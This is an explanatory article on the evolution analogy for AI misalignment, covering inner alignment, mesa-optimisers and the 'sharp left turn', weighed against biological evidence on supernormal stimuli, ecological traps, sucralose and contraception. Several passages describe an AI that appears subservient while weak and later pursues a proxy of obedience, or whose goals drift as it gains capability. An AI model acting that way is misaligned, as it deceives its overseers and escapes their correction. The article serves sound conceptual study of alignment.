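# Natural selection as an analogy for AI misalignment: proxy goals, contraception and the limits of the comparison

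## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

The argument from evolution is an analogy used in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on the goals people intend them to have. Writers use it to explain how an AI system could come to pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. They treat humans as an earlier case of this, because natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet few people today particularly want to spread their own. Writers on alignment disagree about how much this implies about AI, and some think the comparison misleads more than it helps.

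In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured, in human ancestors as in other species, whatever raised inclusive fitness, which is roughly an individual's success in spreading its genes.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. They want sex, food, status and children, and many of them use contraception, which lets them have the sex without the children.
3. Developers produce an AI system in a comparable way, by adjusting it again and again so that it scores better on a training objective.
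4. So a system trained on an objective need not pursue that objective.

Short statements of the argument often omit the third step, which is needed to connect the human case to AI. Critics have attacked every premise. Some deny that natural selection has a single standard that any creature could adopt as its goal, some think contraception is a poor example, and some compare AI training to lifetime learning (what a brain learns between birth and death) rather than to the selection of genes.

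### Terms from biology

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences affect how many descendants individuals leave. The process involves no planning or preference. Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*, describes it as only a statistical difference in reproductive success, and notes that survival alone is not enough because a sterile organism normally passes on no genes, however long it lives.

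Suppose that in a sooty wood dark moths leave four surviving offspring each and pale moths three, because birds spot the pale ones more easily, and that offspring take after their parents. If the two colours start out equally common, the share of dark moths after $n$ generations is

$$\frac{4^n}{4^n+3^n}$$

which comes to 57 percent after one generation and 88 percent after seven. No moth has tried to become darker.

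Counting offspring leaves out the genes that an individual helps to spread through relatives. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help them can become more common even if the helper has fewer young of her own. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives. A child inherits half of its mother's genes, and her full sister's child carries on average a quarter of them by shared descent. A woman whose help saves two of her sister's children has therefore done about as much for her genes as if she had raised one more child herself. Forum writers often call inclusive fitness "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF.

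Natural selection has given animals drives, which are evolved motives such as hunger, lust or care for infants. The ancestral environment of a drive is the set of conditions in which selection shaped it. A taste for sugar helped people when sugar came in fruit and hunger was common, and the same taste now draws them to ice cream. Sweetness is a proxy goal because people pursue it for its own sake, while selection favoured that pursuit because sweetness used to accompany the calories people needed to survive.

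### Terms from machine learning

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers choose a score, called the training objective, and let a program change the weights until the score is good, rather than setting them by hand. Engineers call the score a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better.

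Gradient descent is the usual way of changing the weights, and a program with a single weight shows how it works. The program estimates the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by a weight $w$, and the loss is the square of the error. For a flat with an area of 1 and a price of 3, in arbitrary units, the loss is $(w-3)^2$ and its slope is $2(w-3)$. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. If $w$ starts at 1, the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 1.4 and reduces the loss from 4 to 2.56. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3. Training a large network applies the same procedure to billions of weights at once, and engineers can see the loss fall without knowing what the weights have come to represent.

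In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary agent that learns to move through mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors are red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise would have produced exactly the same rewards, so we cannot tell from the agent's rewards which rule it has learned to follow. If it is then put in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, it may still go to the doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects.

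The change from red doors to blue ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those it meets later. An agent that heads for the red objects shows a failure of inner alignment, the match between the training objective and the goals the trained system ends up with. Outer alignment is the match between what the designers want and the training objective they write down. It could fail in the same maze if the designers wanted an agent that finds the way out of a building, but half the doors opened onto cupboards. An agent that had learned the objective perfectly would then often end up in a cupboard instead of outside.

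The argument from evolution concerns inner alignment. Inclusive fitness corresponds to the training objective, human drives to the trained system's goals, and the modern world, with its sweet shops and pharmacies, to the maze with blue doors.

### How the argument developed

The idea that people can act against whatever would spread their genes predates its use in discussions of AI. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) wrote about genes as if they had purposes, but warned that this was "only a metaphor" for the fact that the genes whose effects people see in the world are those whose effects happen to multiply them. He also wrote, in a line reproduced by Quotewise, that "we, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". In another sentence from the book, quoted in Arnon Grunberg's *Rebellion*, he gives contraception as a small example of such rebellion.

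Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up a related theme in 2007 in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued, in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. Yudkowsky's example is taste and does not involve contraception. Taste buds that once led people to scarce calories do not readjust when calories become cheap and harmful, just as a Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended. He used evolution to show that the history explaining why an organism has a trait is not a goal inside the organism.

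Hubinger and colleagues applied the example to machine learning. They asked when a trained network will itself search among possible actions or plans for those that score well by some internal standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, its standard the mesa-objective, and the training objective the base objective. (Their definition of inner alignment covers only such networks, but the term is also used more loosely for any trained system with goals.) They used evolution to show how one search process can produce a second one with a different objective. Selection produced brains, brains make plans, and a person's plan not to have children may suit that person well but score badly on fitness. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny and offer it as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

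Two texts from 2022 rely far more heavily on the evolution analogy. *AGI Ruin*, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. He uses human evolution to argue that even intensive training on an exact, simple objective does not give the resulting mind that objective. On his account, people still served genetic fitness after they took up farming and stopped only much later, when contraception and many other technologies arrived very quickly by the standards of genetic change. He expects many AI safeguards to fail together in the same way after a sharp gain in ability.

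His colleague Nate Soares developed one part of this in *A central AI alignment problem*, which uses evolution to show that a system's abilities can extend to new fields while its alignment does not, an event he calls the "sharp left turn". Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not reason about genes. Humans can, and they have also flown to the moon, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness once they understood it, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks the general reason is that systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks. Almost any training therefore pushes a system towards competence, but no comparable pressure pushes its goals towards the ones its makers prefer.

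Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which contends that superintelligent AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses the argument to answer the intuitive idea that developers who keep selecting for friendly systems will end up with friendly systems. *IABIED Book Review* retells the book's fable of two aliens who try to forecast what evolved humans will want. One expects people to care about fitness itself, and so to eat only for nourishment and have sex only when it leads to offspring. The other expects people to have various drives that merely correlated with fitness, and turns out to be right when humans invent contraception and sucralose, a sweetener without calories.

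The book uses evolution to argue that the process that shaped a mind is a poor guide to what that mind will want in new conditions. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases the core of the argument similarly and includes the peacock's taste for enormous tails among the things that would have been hard to predict. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares emphasised that a small difference between what people pursued and what selection favoured became a large one once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos.

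### The weak form and the strong form

These authors do not all make the same claim, and people debating the argument on forums have distinguished two versions of it. The weak version is that a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective. An evolved drive keeps operating even when it no longer has the results for which selection favoured it, so developers who train a system to do X in one setting have no particular reason to expect it to keep serving X once the setting has changed enough. The weak version does not specify how far the system might stray. The strong version is that the system's goals will by default differ so drastically from the training objective that an observer could hardly recognise the objective in what the system does.

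Hubinger and colleagues keep to the weak form, writing that human behaviour is "not necessarily aligned with evolution". Soares writes that alignment *predictably* fails to carry over. The 2025 book goes further still, calling the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, shows the difference between the two forms. The optimist readily agrees that training a system on a reward need not make it pursue that reward, and she calls the opposite view a dumb idea. But she disagrees with the pessimist's conclusion that the goals of the first superintelligence will bear no resemblance to the objective its makers used. She thinks people can learn to predict which goals a given kind of training produces and choose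 the training accordingly.

Some defenders of the argument see no need for two forms because they think the weak one already leads to drastic results. Blinking leaves almost no choice of behaviour, but curiosity and the fear of death leave nearly everything to reasoning, so the same motive can produce entirely new conduct once circumstances allow it. For most of history nobody could do anything about smallpox, and then people with quite ordinary motives eradicated it. An AI system whose goals had always been slightly wrong might likewise behave well until it had new options, and then act in ways its makers had never seen. Critics reply that an ancient parent who had lost a child to disease would have understood and welcomed the smallpox campaign. The strong form is a claim about goals, and the example shows that conduct can change completely while the values behind it stay familiar.

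Each form therefore needs its own evidence. One clear case of an optimisation process producing a mind with goals other than what the process optimised for would show that this can happen, which is nearly all the weak form claims. The strong form makes a claim about what usually happens and how far it goes. A single species can support that claim only when combined with a close likeness between selection and training, tests on AI systems, or a theoretical reason such as the one Soares gives about competence and goals. Yudkowsky, in his list for MIRI, still thinks the human case deserves great weight, because it is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence.

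## How natural selection produces drives instead of a wish for fitness

The relevance of the human case to AI depends partly on why people have drives instead of a wish for fitness. The case has wider significance if selection normally produces drives than if they result from some accident of primate history, which other optimisation processes need not repeat.

### From a difference in taste to a change in genes

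The taste for sugar shows how natural selection produces a drive. Among foraging animals whose taste for sugar varies partly because of their genes, those with a stronger taste eat more ripe fruit, survive a little better and raise slightly more young, which inherit the genes. The strong taste becomes a little more common in each generation until nearly every animal has it.

An animal's motives affect natural selection only through its behaviour, and that behaviour matters only through the number of young that survive and carry the animal's genes.

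In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether AI systems might evolve by natural selection, Boudry and Friederich use the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. The conditions include neither DNA nor motives.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had moved into evolutionary theory, published an equation that expresses the same process in one line. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it in a form close to this:

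$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is an individual's value for some measurable trait. Gardner's examples include antler size and the tendency to help others. The left-hand side, $\Delta \bar{z}$, is the change in the trait's average value from parents to offspring. An individual's relative fitness, $w$, is the number of offspring it leaves divided by the population's average number, so the average of $w$ is always 1. On the right, $\Delta z$ is the difference in trait value between a parent and its offspring, and $\operatorname{E}$ means the average over all parents.

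The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. Gardner calls this term "selection". It equals the variance of the trait (how much individuals differ in it) multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. So if all individuals have the same value of the trait, the term is zero, however useful a different value would be.

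The last term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers everything that makes offspring differ systematically from their parents. It gives more weight to parents with many offspring, and it is zero if offspring are on average exactly like their parents.

The equation takes only a few lines to derive. Each parent contributes to the offspring generation in proportion to $w$, so the offspring's average is $\operatorname{E}(w(z+\Delta z))$. Subtracting the parents' average leaves

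$$\operatorname{E}(wz) - \operatorname{E}(z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

and since $\operatorname{E}(w)=1$, the first two terms are the same as $\operatorname{E}(wz)-\operatorname{E}(w)\operatorname{E}(z)$, which is the definition of the covariance.

So the equation contains reproduction, in $w$, and heredity, in $\Delta z$, but it has no separate term for what an individual wants. A motive can be the trait, for example if $z$ is the strength of an animal's wish to have many descendants. The wish then spreads if the animals that have it leave more offspring and the offspring inherit it, just as a taste for fruit or a thicker coat would. Being a wish for what $w$ measures gives it no additional advantage. When Gardner calls $w$ the "target of selection", he is describing its place in the covariance, not claiming that anything aims at it.

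Some theorists consider the equation empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's stock answer that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that this answer is very informative to a child who doesn't know the game, and that the equation is similarly useful as a general definition of selection. Both sides agree that no predictions follow from the equation alone. It therefore can't establish that selection will favour drives over a wish for fitness, which depends on how much each helps or hinders reproduction in a given environment.

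### An invented population

Natural selection can favor a drive over reasoning about fitness even when the drive produces only slightly more offspring. Suppose that each animal in a population has one parent and inherits its way of choosing food. Half of the animals eat whatever tastes sweet, and the other half work out which food will give them the most descendants. In the ancestral environment both kinds eat the same fruit, but reasoning takes time and requires a larger brain, which needs more food. As a result, the animals with the drive leave an average of 4.0 young each, and the reasoners leave 3.8.

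The drive's share of the next generation is 4.0 / (4.0 + 3.8), or 51.3 percent. To get this from the Price equation, score an animal 1 if it has the drive and 0 if it does not, as *The general version of Hamilton's rule* does for the presence or absence of a gene. The average of the scores is then the drive's share of the population. The average number of young is 3.9, so the relative fitness of the animals with the drive is 4.0/3.9, or about 1.026, and the covariance is

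$$0.5 \times 1.026 - 1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.013$$

That is the rise of 1.3 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because the young are just like their parents.

Imperfect heredity can change the drive's share more than selection does. Suppose one in ten of the reasoners' young grows up with the drive instead, perhaps because reasoning well about descendants depends on many genes that are rarely inherited together. The transmission term then adds another 4.9 percentage points, and the drive's share rises to 56.2 percent in one generation.

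Even with perfect heredity, a small advantage compounds. If animals with the drive have 4.0 young for every 3.8 that reasoners have, they make up 62.5 percent of the population after ten generations, 92.9 percent after fifty and 99.4 percent after a hundred. After two hundred generations, only about one animal in 28,500 would be a reasoner, so a population of ten thousand would probably have none left.

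Suppose a new plant arrives whose fruit is very sweet but contains almost no nourishment. The animals with the drive fill up on it and leave 2 young each. The reasoners ignore it, have more of the good fruit to themselves, and leave 6 each. If the two kinds are still equally common when the plant arrives, the drive's share falls from 50 to 25 percent in one generation, since 2 / (2 + 6) is a quarter. If the plant arrives after a hundred generations, the reasoners' share rises only from 0.6 to 1.7 percent in the first generation. If it arrives after the last reasoner has died, the variance is zero and so is the selection term. Every animal then keeps eating the new fruit and leaving 2 young until a mutation produces an alternative.

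Selection can't preserve a variant just because it will be useful later. But the example works only because of the numbers chosen. If the reasoners had left 4.1 young in the old environment, they would have replaced the others, and a wish for descendants would have become normal. So we need some reason to think that reasoning about descendants would, on balance, have left our ancestors with fewer young.

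### Why drives win

Information about descendants comes too late for an animal to learn from it. A forager who eats an unfamiliar berry knows within seconds whether it is sweet and within hours whether it has made her ill. Any effect on how many grandchildren she has appears decades later, mixed up with the effects of everything else she did. She also has only one life to learn from. Suppose that, as in the example, one way of living yields 4.0 children on average and another 3.8, and that family sizes vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2. An observer would have to compare roughly 800 families of each kind to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. No forager could do that, but selection can still favor the first way of living in a large population, because the bigger families supply more of the next generation.

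Cues, on the other hand, take little time or effort to use. This matters because an animal may have to choose a breeding site quickly. Male red-backed shrikes, small insect-eating birds that winter in southern Africa, reach their European breeding sites between late April and late May, and pairs normally raise a single brood before the end of July (Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues, 2011, *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*). A male cannot wait to find out how many chicks a territory would produce. He has to choose by what he can see on arrival, such as the vegetation, and for most of the species' history that was presumably good enough.

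Reasoning about genes also requires the idea of a gene, which no animal had until humans worked it out very recently. Even a vaguer wish for many descendants would have done little for an animal that did not know that fruit contains energy or that mating leads to births months later. An animal that enjoys fruit and sex doesn't need to know any of this. The invented population, in which half the animals already reason about their descendants, therefore gives the wish for fitness a far better start than it can have had in reality. Our ancestors probably never included a group of such reasoners for selection to weed out.

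These points explain how animals become what Tooby and Cosmides called adaptation executers. An animal in effect inherits a set of rules connecting cues to responses, such as "if it tastes sweet, eat more of it". Each rule spread because of its average results in past environments. The animal applies the rule now but has no mechanism for checking whether it still produces those results. In ecology, *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* similarly uses the term "Darwinian algorithms" for cognitive programs that past selection shaped and that can produce the wrong behaviour in new conditions.

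The rules need not be rigid, since many animals can learn. But an animal usually learns from another cue, such as a full stomach or a lost nest, and never from a count of its descendants. It also makes some choices only once in its life, so it can't improve at them by trial and error.

### Following the cue without the benefit

If animals respond to cues, they should still pursue a cue when an experimenter separates it from the benefit that used to come with it. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen tested this with herring gull chicks. Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half, and chicks peck at the patch to make the parent bring up food. In 1948 Tinbergen described showing chicks model heads with patches of different colours, and the study became a textbook demonstration that they prefer red.

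In Tinbergen's original data, however, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at the one with a red patch, as Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues point out in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the chicks the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without running a corrected experiment. Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of his models. When they showed the red-patched model more often, the chicks did not peck at it most, and their interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks pecked most at the red-patched one, and the ranking of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's conclusion was therefore about right, although the chicks were evidently also learning that the models gave them nothing.

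In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that gull chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill, even though the rod looks much less like a gull. Such an object is called a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a cue that draws a stronger response than the real thing. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod resembles the bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, with the red patch stretched out. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, studied the effect over three breeding seasons on the island of Flat Holm and found little support for this explanation. She found that chicks preferred food that was red, thin or striped like the rod, so the rod may trigger a preference for worms and small fish. But she could not rule out that the preference is a by-product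 of how a chick's nervous system works.

The argument about drives depends little on which explanation is correct, because in all of them the chick responds to features that used to come with food. Ross-Smith also found that newly hatched chicks peck at a wide range of objects and quickly change their responses with experience, so the inherited rule is only a starting point.

Her survey of other species includes female widowbirds that prefer males whose tails experimenters have lengthened, and male silver-washed fritillaries, a kind of butterfly, that respond most to an artificially fast version of the female's wing flashes. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen, replaced real eggs with about two hundred decorated fakes in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls cared little about colour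 or spots. They left flat eggs beside the nest but went to great lengths to recover an oversized one, even a square one with rounded corners.

Exaggerated stimuli work because selection could act only on responses to things that ancestral animals met. Preferring the bigger egg may have served gulls well, and no real egg was large enough to reveal the flaw in that rule. Ross-Smith explains that such a preference can stay hidden until an animal meets the right object. Learning in a single lifetime can produce a similar effect, which psychologists call peak shift. An animal rewarded for responding to one colour of light, but not to a neighbouring colour, learns a direction along the spectrum as well as a colour. It often responds most strongly to a third colour, which lies beyond the rewarded colour on the side away from the unrewarded one.

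But not every exaggerated signal works. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and biologists have long thought that the chick's intense begging calls make its foster parents work harder. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports what happened when researchers played these calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows did not bring more food, and the males brought less. So we can't predict which exaggerations of a cue will work just from knowing that an animal responds to it.

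The best-known case in insects involves beer bottles, which, unlike the objects in these experiments, were not designed to fool animals. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded bottles. In September 1981, near the town of Dongara, Gwynne and Rentz saw males flying a metre or two above the ground, apparently looking for the large, flightless females. Twice they watched a male drop onto a squat brown beer bottle, which Australians call a stubby. They then set out four stubbies on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males climbed on in total. Gwynne and Rentz remarked that the beetles "did not leave unless displaced by us" (quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name*, 2013), and one male held on while ants bit his genitals.

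Females are golden brown and covered in small dimples, and the bottles were golden brown with rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour and the light reflected from the bumps triggered the males' mating behaviour. The beer did not attract them, since the bottles had long been dry. Half an hour with four bottles is too short a test to show which feature mattered, or how many young the beetles lost through their mistake. KUNC's story ends with brewers removing the bumps to protect the beetles, but that motive seems to be only a rumour.

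Ecologists have measured such losses in what they call ecological traps. An animal is in an ecological trap if it prefers a habitat where it reproduces less successfully than it would in another available habitat. To demonstrate a trap, researchers have to measure both what the animals prefer and how well they breed. Hollander and colleagues did this for the red-backed shrike. In southern Belgium the birds nest on farmland with bushes, and also in the large clearings that foresters now create by felling spruce plantations. The researchers surveyed 118 sites throughout the arrival season each year from 2008 to 2010 and recorded when each male settled.

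Males settled in the forest clearings on average more than three days earlier than on the farmland, and higher-quality males, judged by features such as wing length, settled there earlier than others. Yet nests on the farmland succeeded more often and produced more young in better condition. These comparisons draw on 300 arrival dates, 438 records of nest success and measurements of 1,001 nestlings, and the pattern was much the same every year. Arrival order is an indirect measure of preference, since the researchers could not offer wild birds a controlled choice. But earlier settlement by the higher-quality males is hard to explain if the birds preferred the farmland.

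Hollander and colleagues suggest that the preference dates from before there were farms, when shrikes may have bred in gaps that storms and fires opened in natural forests. A felled plantation probably resembles such a gap, so the birds may be following a cue that was reliable thousands of years ago.

In some traps the false cue is supernormal, meaning stronger than the natural one. Certain aquatic insects are drawn to polarised light, which water reflects. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how some roads and buildings reflect this light more strongly than streams do, so the insects lay their eggs there and the eggs die.

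Animals that make such mistakes leave fewer young, but selection can correct the mistakes only if some animals inherit a tendency to choose differently, as the invented population showed. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites for ten generations, selecting them according to which host plant they chose. Unexpectedly, the mites' preference did not evolve. They kept choosing cucumber over tomato even though cucumber had become the worse choice for them. One possible reason is that the mites differed too little in the relevant genes, which would leave the variance in the Price equation close to zero.

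### Sweetness and sucralose

Human taste responds both to exaggerated cues and to cues that have lost their benefit. Ice cream is an exaggerated cue that still provides calories. People also enjoy sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener that separates taste from nourishment much as contraception separates sex from children.

A male beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle presumably cannot tell that he has made a mistake, but people who put sucralose in their coffee can know that it has no calories, and many choose it for that reason. Knowing this does not make it taste less sweet. This is better evidence of a proxy goal than the beetles provide, because it rules out the explanation that people are seeking calories and have merely been deceived.

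Sucralose is poor evidence that people no longer want what helps them survive. People with plenty to eat may well be healthier if they avoid excess sugar, and there is no obvious reason to expect sucralose users to have fewer children. Selection also gave people hunger, and someone who had not eaten for two days would presumably choose sugar over sucralose. Other drives, such as hunger, limit the damage that a taste for sweetness can do, at least while they still work.

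In a passage that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI might act subservient while it is "young and dumb", but warn that nobody knows how to stop it from later "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience". They mean that training might make the AI like something that merely accompanied obedience, and that a more capable AI could find a way to get that thing without obeying anyone.

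Hanson doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's broader claim that we can learn nothing about what a creature will want later from its history of selection or training. The food case partly supports him, because forecasts improve with knowledge of the drive itself and the conditions that shaped it. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured reproduction could hardly have predicted desserts. If they also knew that human ancestors lived partly on fruit and often went hungry, they could have guessed that later humans would like concentrated sugar. If they had studied the tongue, they could have guessed that a substance with the right chemical shape would please people without feeding them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that such forecasts easily fail even when researchers know a good deal about the animal, as in the case of the barn swallows.

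## What contraception did to the link between sex and children

People who use contraception usually know that sex could otherwise lead to pregnancy, much as people who use sucralose know that it has no calories. But contraception can reduce fitness far more, because someone who avoids sugar can still have children. This is probably why writers on alignment mention contraception so often. In the popular version of the example, people had children because they wanted sex, until technology let them have sex without having children.

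That account is roughly right about sex, but it explains small families much less well. Sexual desire was never the only motive for having children, and people limited the size of their families long before the contraceptive pill existed.

### From desire to a surviving child

Sex spreads a person's genes only if several other things follow. It has to lead to conception, the pregnancy has to end in a birth, and the child has to live long enough to have children too. For a year that a woman starts neither pregnant nor nursing, the expected number of surviving children is roughly

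$$S = c \times b \times s$$

where $c$ is the chance that she conceives, $b$ the chance that the pregnancy ends in a live birth, and $s$ the chance that the child reaches adulthood. Suppose that for a couple without contraception these are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Then $S$ is 0.32, or about one surviving child for every three such years. A contraceptive that lowers $c$ to 0.05 brings $S$ down to 0.02, or one surviving child for every fifty years, and the couple can have sex exactly as often as before.

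People have found ways to break the chain at every link.

| Link | Ways of breaking it |
|---|---|
| From desire to sex | Abstinence, late marriage |
| From sex to conception | Withdrawal, condoms, the pill, sterilisation |
| From conception to birth | Abortion |
| From birth to a surviving child | Infanticide, neglect |

Contraception conflicts with people's drives much less than most other ways of having fewer children. Abstinence frustrates the wish for sex, and infanticide goes against the wish to care for a baby, one of parents' strongest. A pill or an implant frustrates neither wish. Our ancestors never encountered these methods, so selection could not have produced an aversion to them.

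Meanwhile, children have become much more likely to survive to adulthood. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation*, estimate from data on hunter-gatherers and historical populations that nearly half of all children died before adulthood. The United Nations department UN DESA reports in its *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* that about 37 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2024, half the rate of 2000. Six births then produced about as many adults as three do now, so a fall in births overstates the fall in surviving children.

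### Fertility and contraceptive use today

Women have on average fewer than half as many children as women did in the 1960s. In *World Fertility 2024*, UN DESA (2025) gives a global fertility rate of 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s and 3.3 in 1990. (The fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her reproductive years at the current birth rates for each age.)

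Demographers call a fertility rate of about 2.1 births per woman the replacement level, because it keeps a population with low mortality and no migration the same size in the long run. Fertility is below 2.1 in 55 percent of countries and areas, which have more than two thirds of the world's people. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine it is below 1. UN DESA expects the world average to reach 2.1 in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100, with a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 2.2 for 2100. A decade earlier, it did not expect the world to reach replacement level until 2073.

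The UN's latest estimate, in UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), puts global fertility at 2.25 children per woman. But Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who conclude that fertility has already dropped below replacement and that world population will peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date. The two economists do not insist on the exact year. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they caution that fertility is only a few hundredths of a child per woman below replacement, which may be less than the error in the statistics.

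Contraceptive use has grown over the same decades. UN DESA (2025) counts 552 million users of modern methods in 1994 and 871 million in 2024. Modern methods include the pill, implants and intra-uterine devices, while withdrawal and timing sex to avoid fertile days count as traditional. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of women wanting to avoid pregnancy who used a modern method nearly doubled, from 29 to 57 percent. According to the 2026 report on the Development Goals, more than 886 million women or their partners use modern methods in 2026. These methods cover 77.2 percent of women of reproductive age who want to avoid pregnancy, up from 76.4 percent in 2015.

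That percentage measures how many women can act on a wish to avoid pregnancy, and it has barely moved in eleven years. It doesn't explain why so many women have the wish, and UN DESA notes that they now have it for longer stretches of their lives. The popular version of the example does little to explain this either, because a person who cared only about sex would not care whether pregnancy followed, except for the trouble it caused.

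### Status, sex and children

If contraception cut only the link between sex and conception, the motives that lead to sex should still be at work. Researchers have tested this with social status. In many traditional societies, high-status men have more wives or lovers and more children than other men, so a drive for status would have helped spread their genes.

In modern societies, it is much less clear that status leads to more children. Daniel Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) reviews evidence that people with more "endowment", such as wealth and success, have fewer children. The exceptions he found were people who had their families during the rise in births between about 1935 and 1960. Vining saw this as a serious problem for sociobiology, the study of social behaviour in terms of natural selection. He took its fundamental postulate to be that individuals use favourable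 environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation, and rich people were evidently not doing so. The evidence is less troubling if people are adaptation executers, because they would then pursue wealth and status whether or not it led to children.

Fertility figures alone are not enough to tell whether people have lost a motive that used to lead to children or still have the motive but no longer have the children. Daniel Pérusse tried to separate these two cases in *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993). He asked more than 400 men in Quebec about their sexual partners and how often they had sex with each, then used their answers to estimate how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception.

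The number of partners matters more than the frequency of sex in such an estimate, because a woman who has conceived can't conceive again for many months. Suppose each act has a 3 percent chance of causing conception. A man who has sex a hundred times with one woman then has a 95 percent chance of causing one pregnancy. If he has sex fifty times with each of two women, he causes 1.56 pregnancies on average.

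Pérusse found no correlation between a man's status and his actual number of children. Status did correlate strongly with the estimated number of conceptions, explaining as much as 62 percent of the variation. He concluded that without contraception and monogamy, high-status men would have had considerably more children than other men.

This is close to what the argument from evolution needs, which is a drive that still produces the same behaviour without the reproductive result. The evidence is weaker than one would like, because men reported their own sex lives, and those who care about status may also exaggerate more. The 62 percent is the highest figure Pérusse obtained and does not apply to men in general. His explanation also relies partly on monogamy, a social rule much older than the pill.

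Later research has also made the break look less complete, at least for men. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, used data on a large group of people born in Britain in one week of 1958. Men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless. Women with higher incomes had fewer children. Nettle and Pollet also compared eight societies and found that wealth made the least difference to men's reproduction in the industrial ones. So the drive for status still increases men's reproduction somewhat, but much less than it does among herders or farmers with several wives.

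### Small families before the pill

Critics of the contraception example point out that people without modern technology can also limit their families, because a newborn dies without care. *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey by the anthropologist David Lancy, gives several cases from South America. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Ayoreo women in Bolivia often had several brief affairs before settling into something like marriage, and often buried the babies born from these affairs. Bugos and McCarthy (1984) recorded 54 infanticides in 141 Ayoreo births.

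These groups show that lust was never enough to produce a surviving child. Someone also had to want to keep the child alive, and parents weighed that wish against others. We can't infer from these groups how common infanticide was in the ancestral environment, since they all lived in the twentieth century and nobody picked them as a representative sample.

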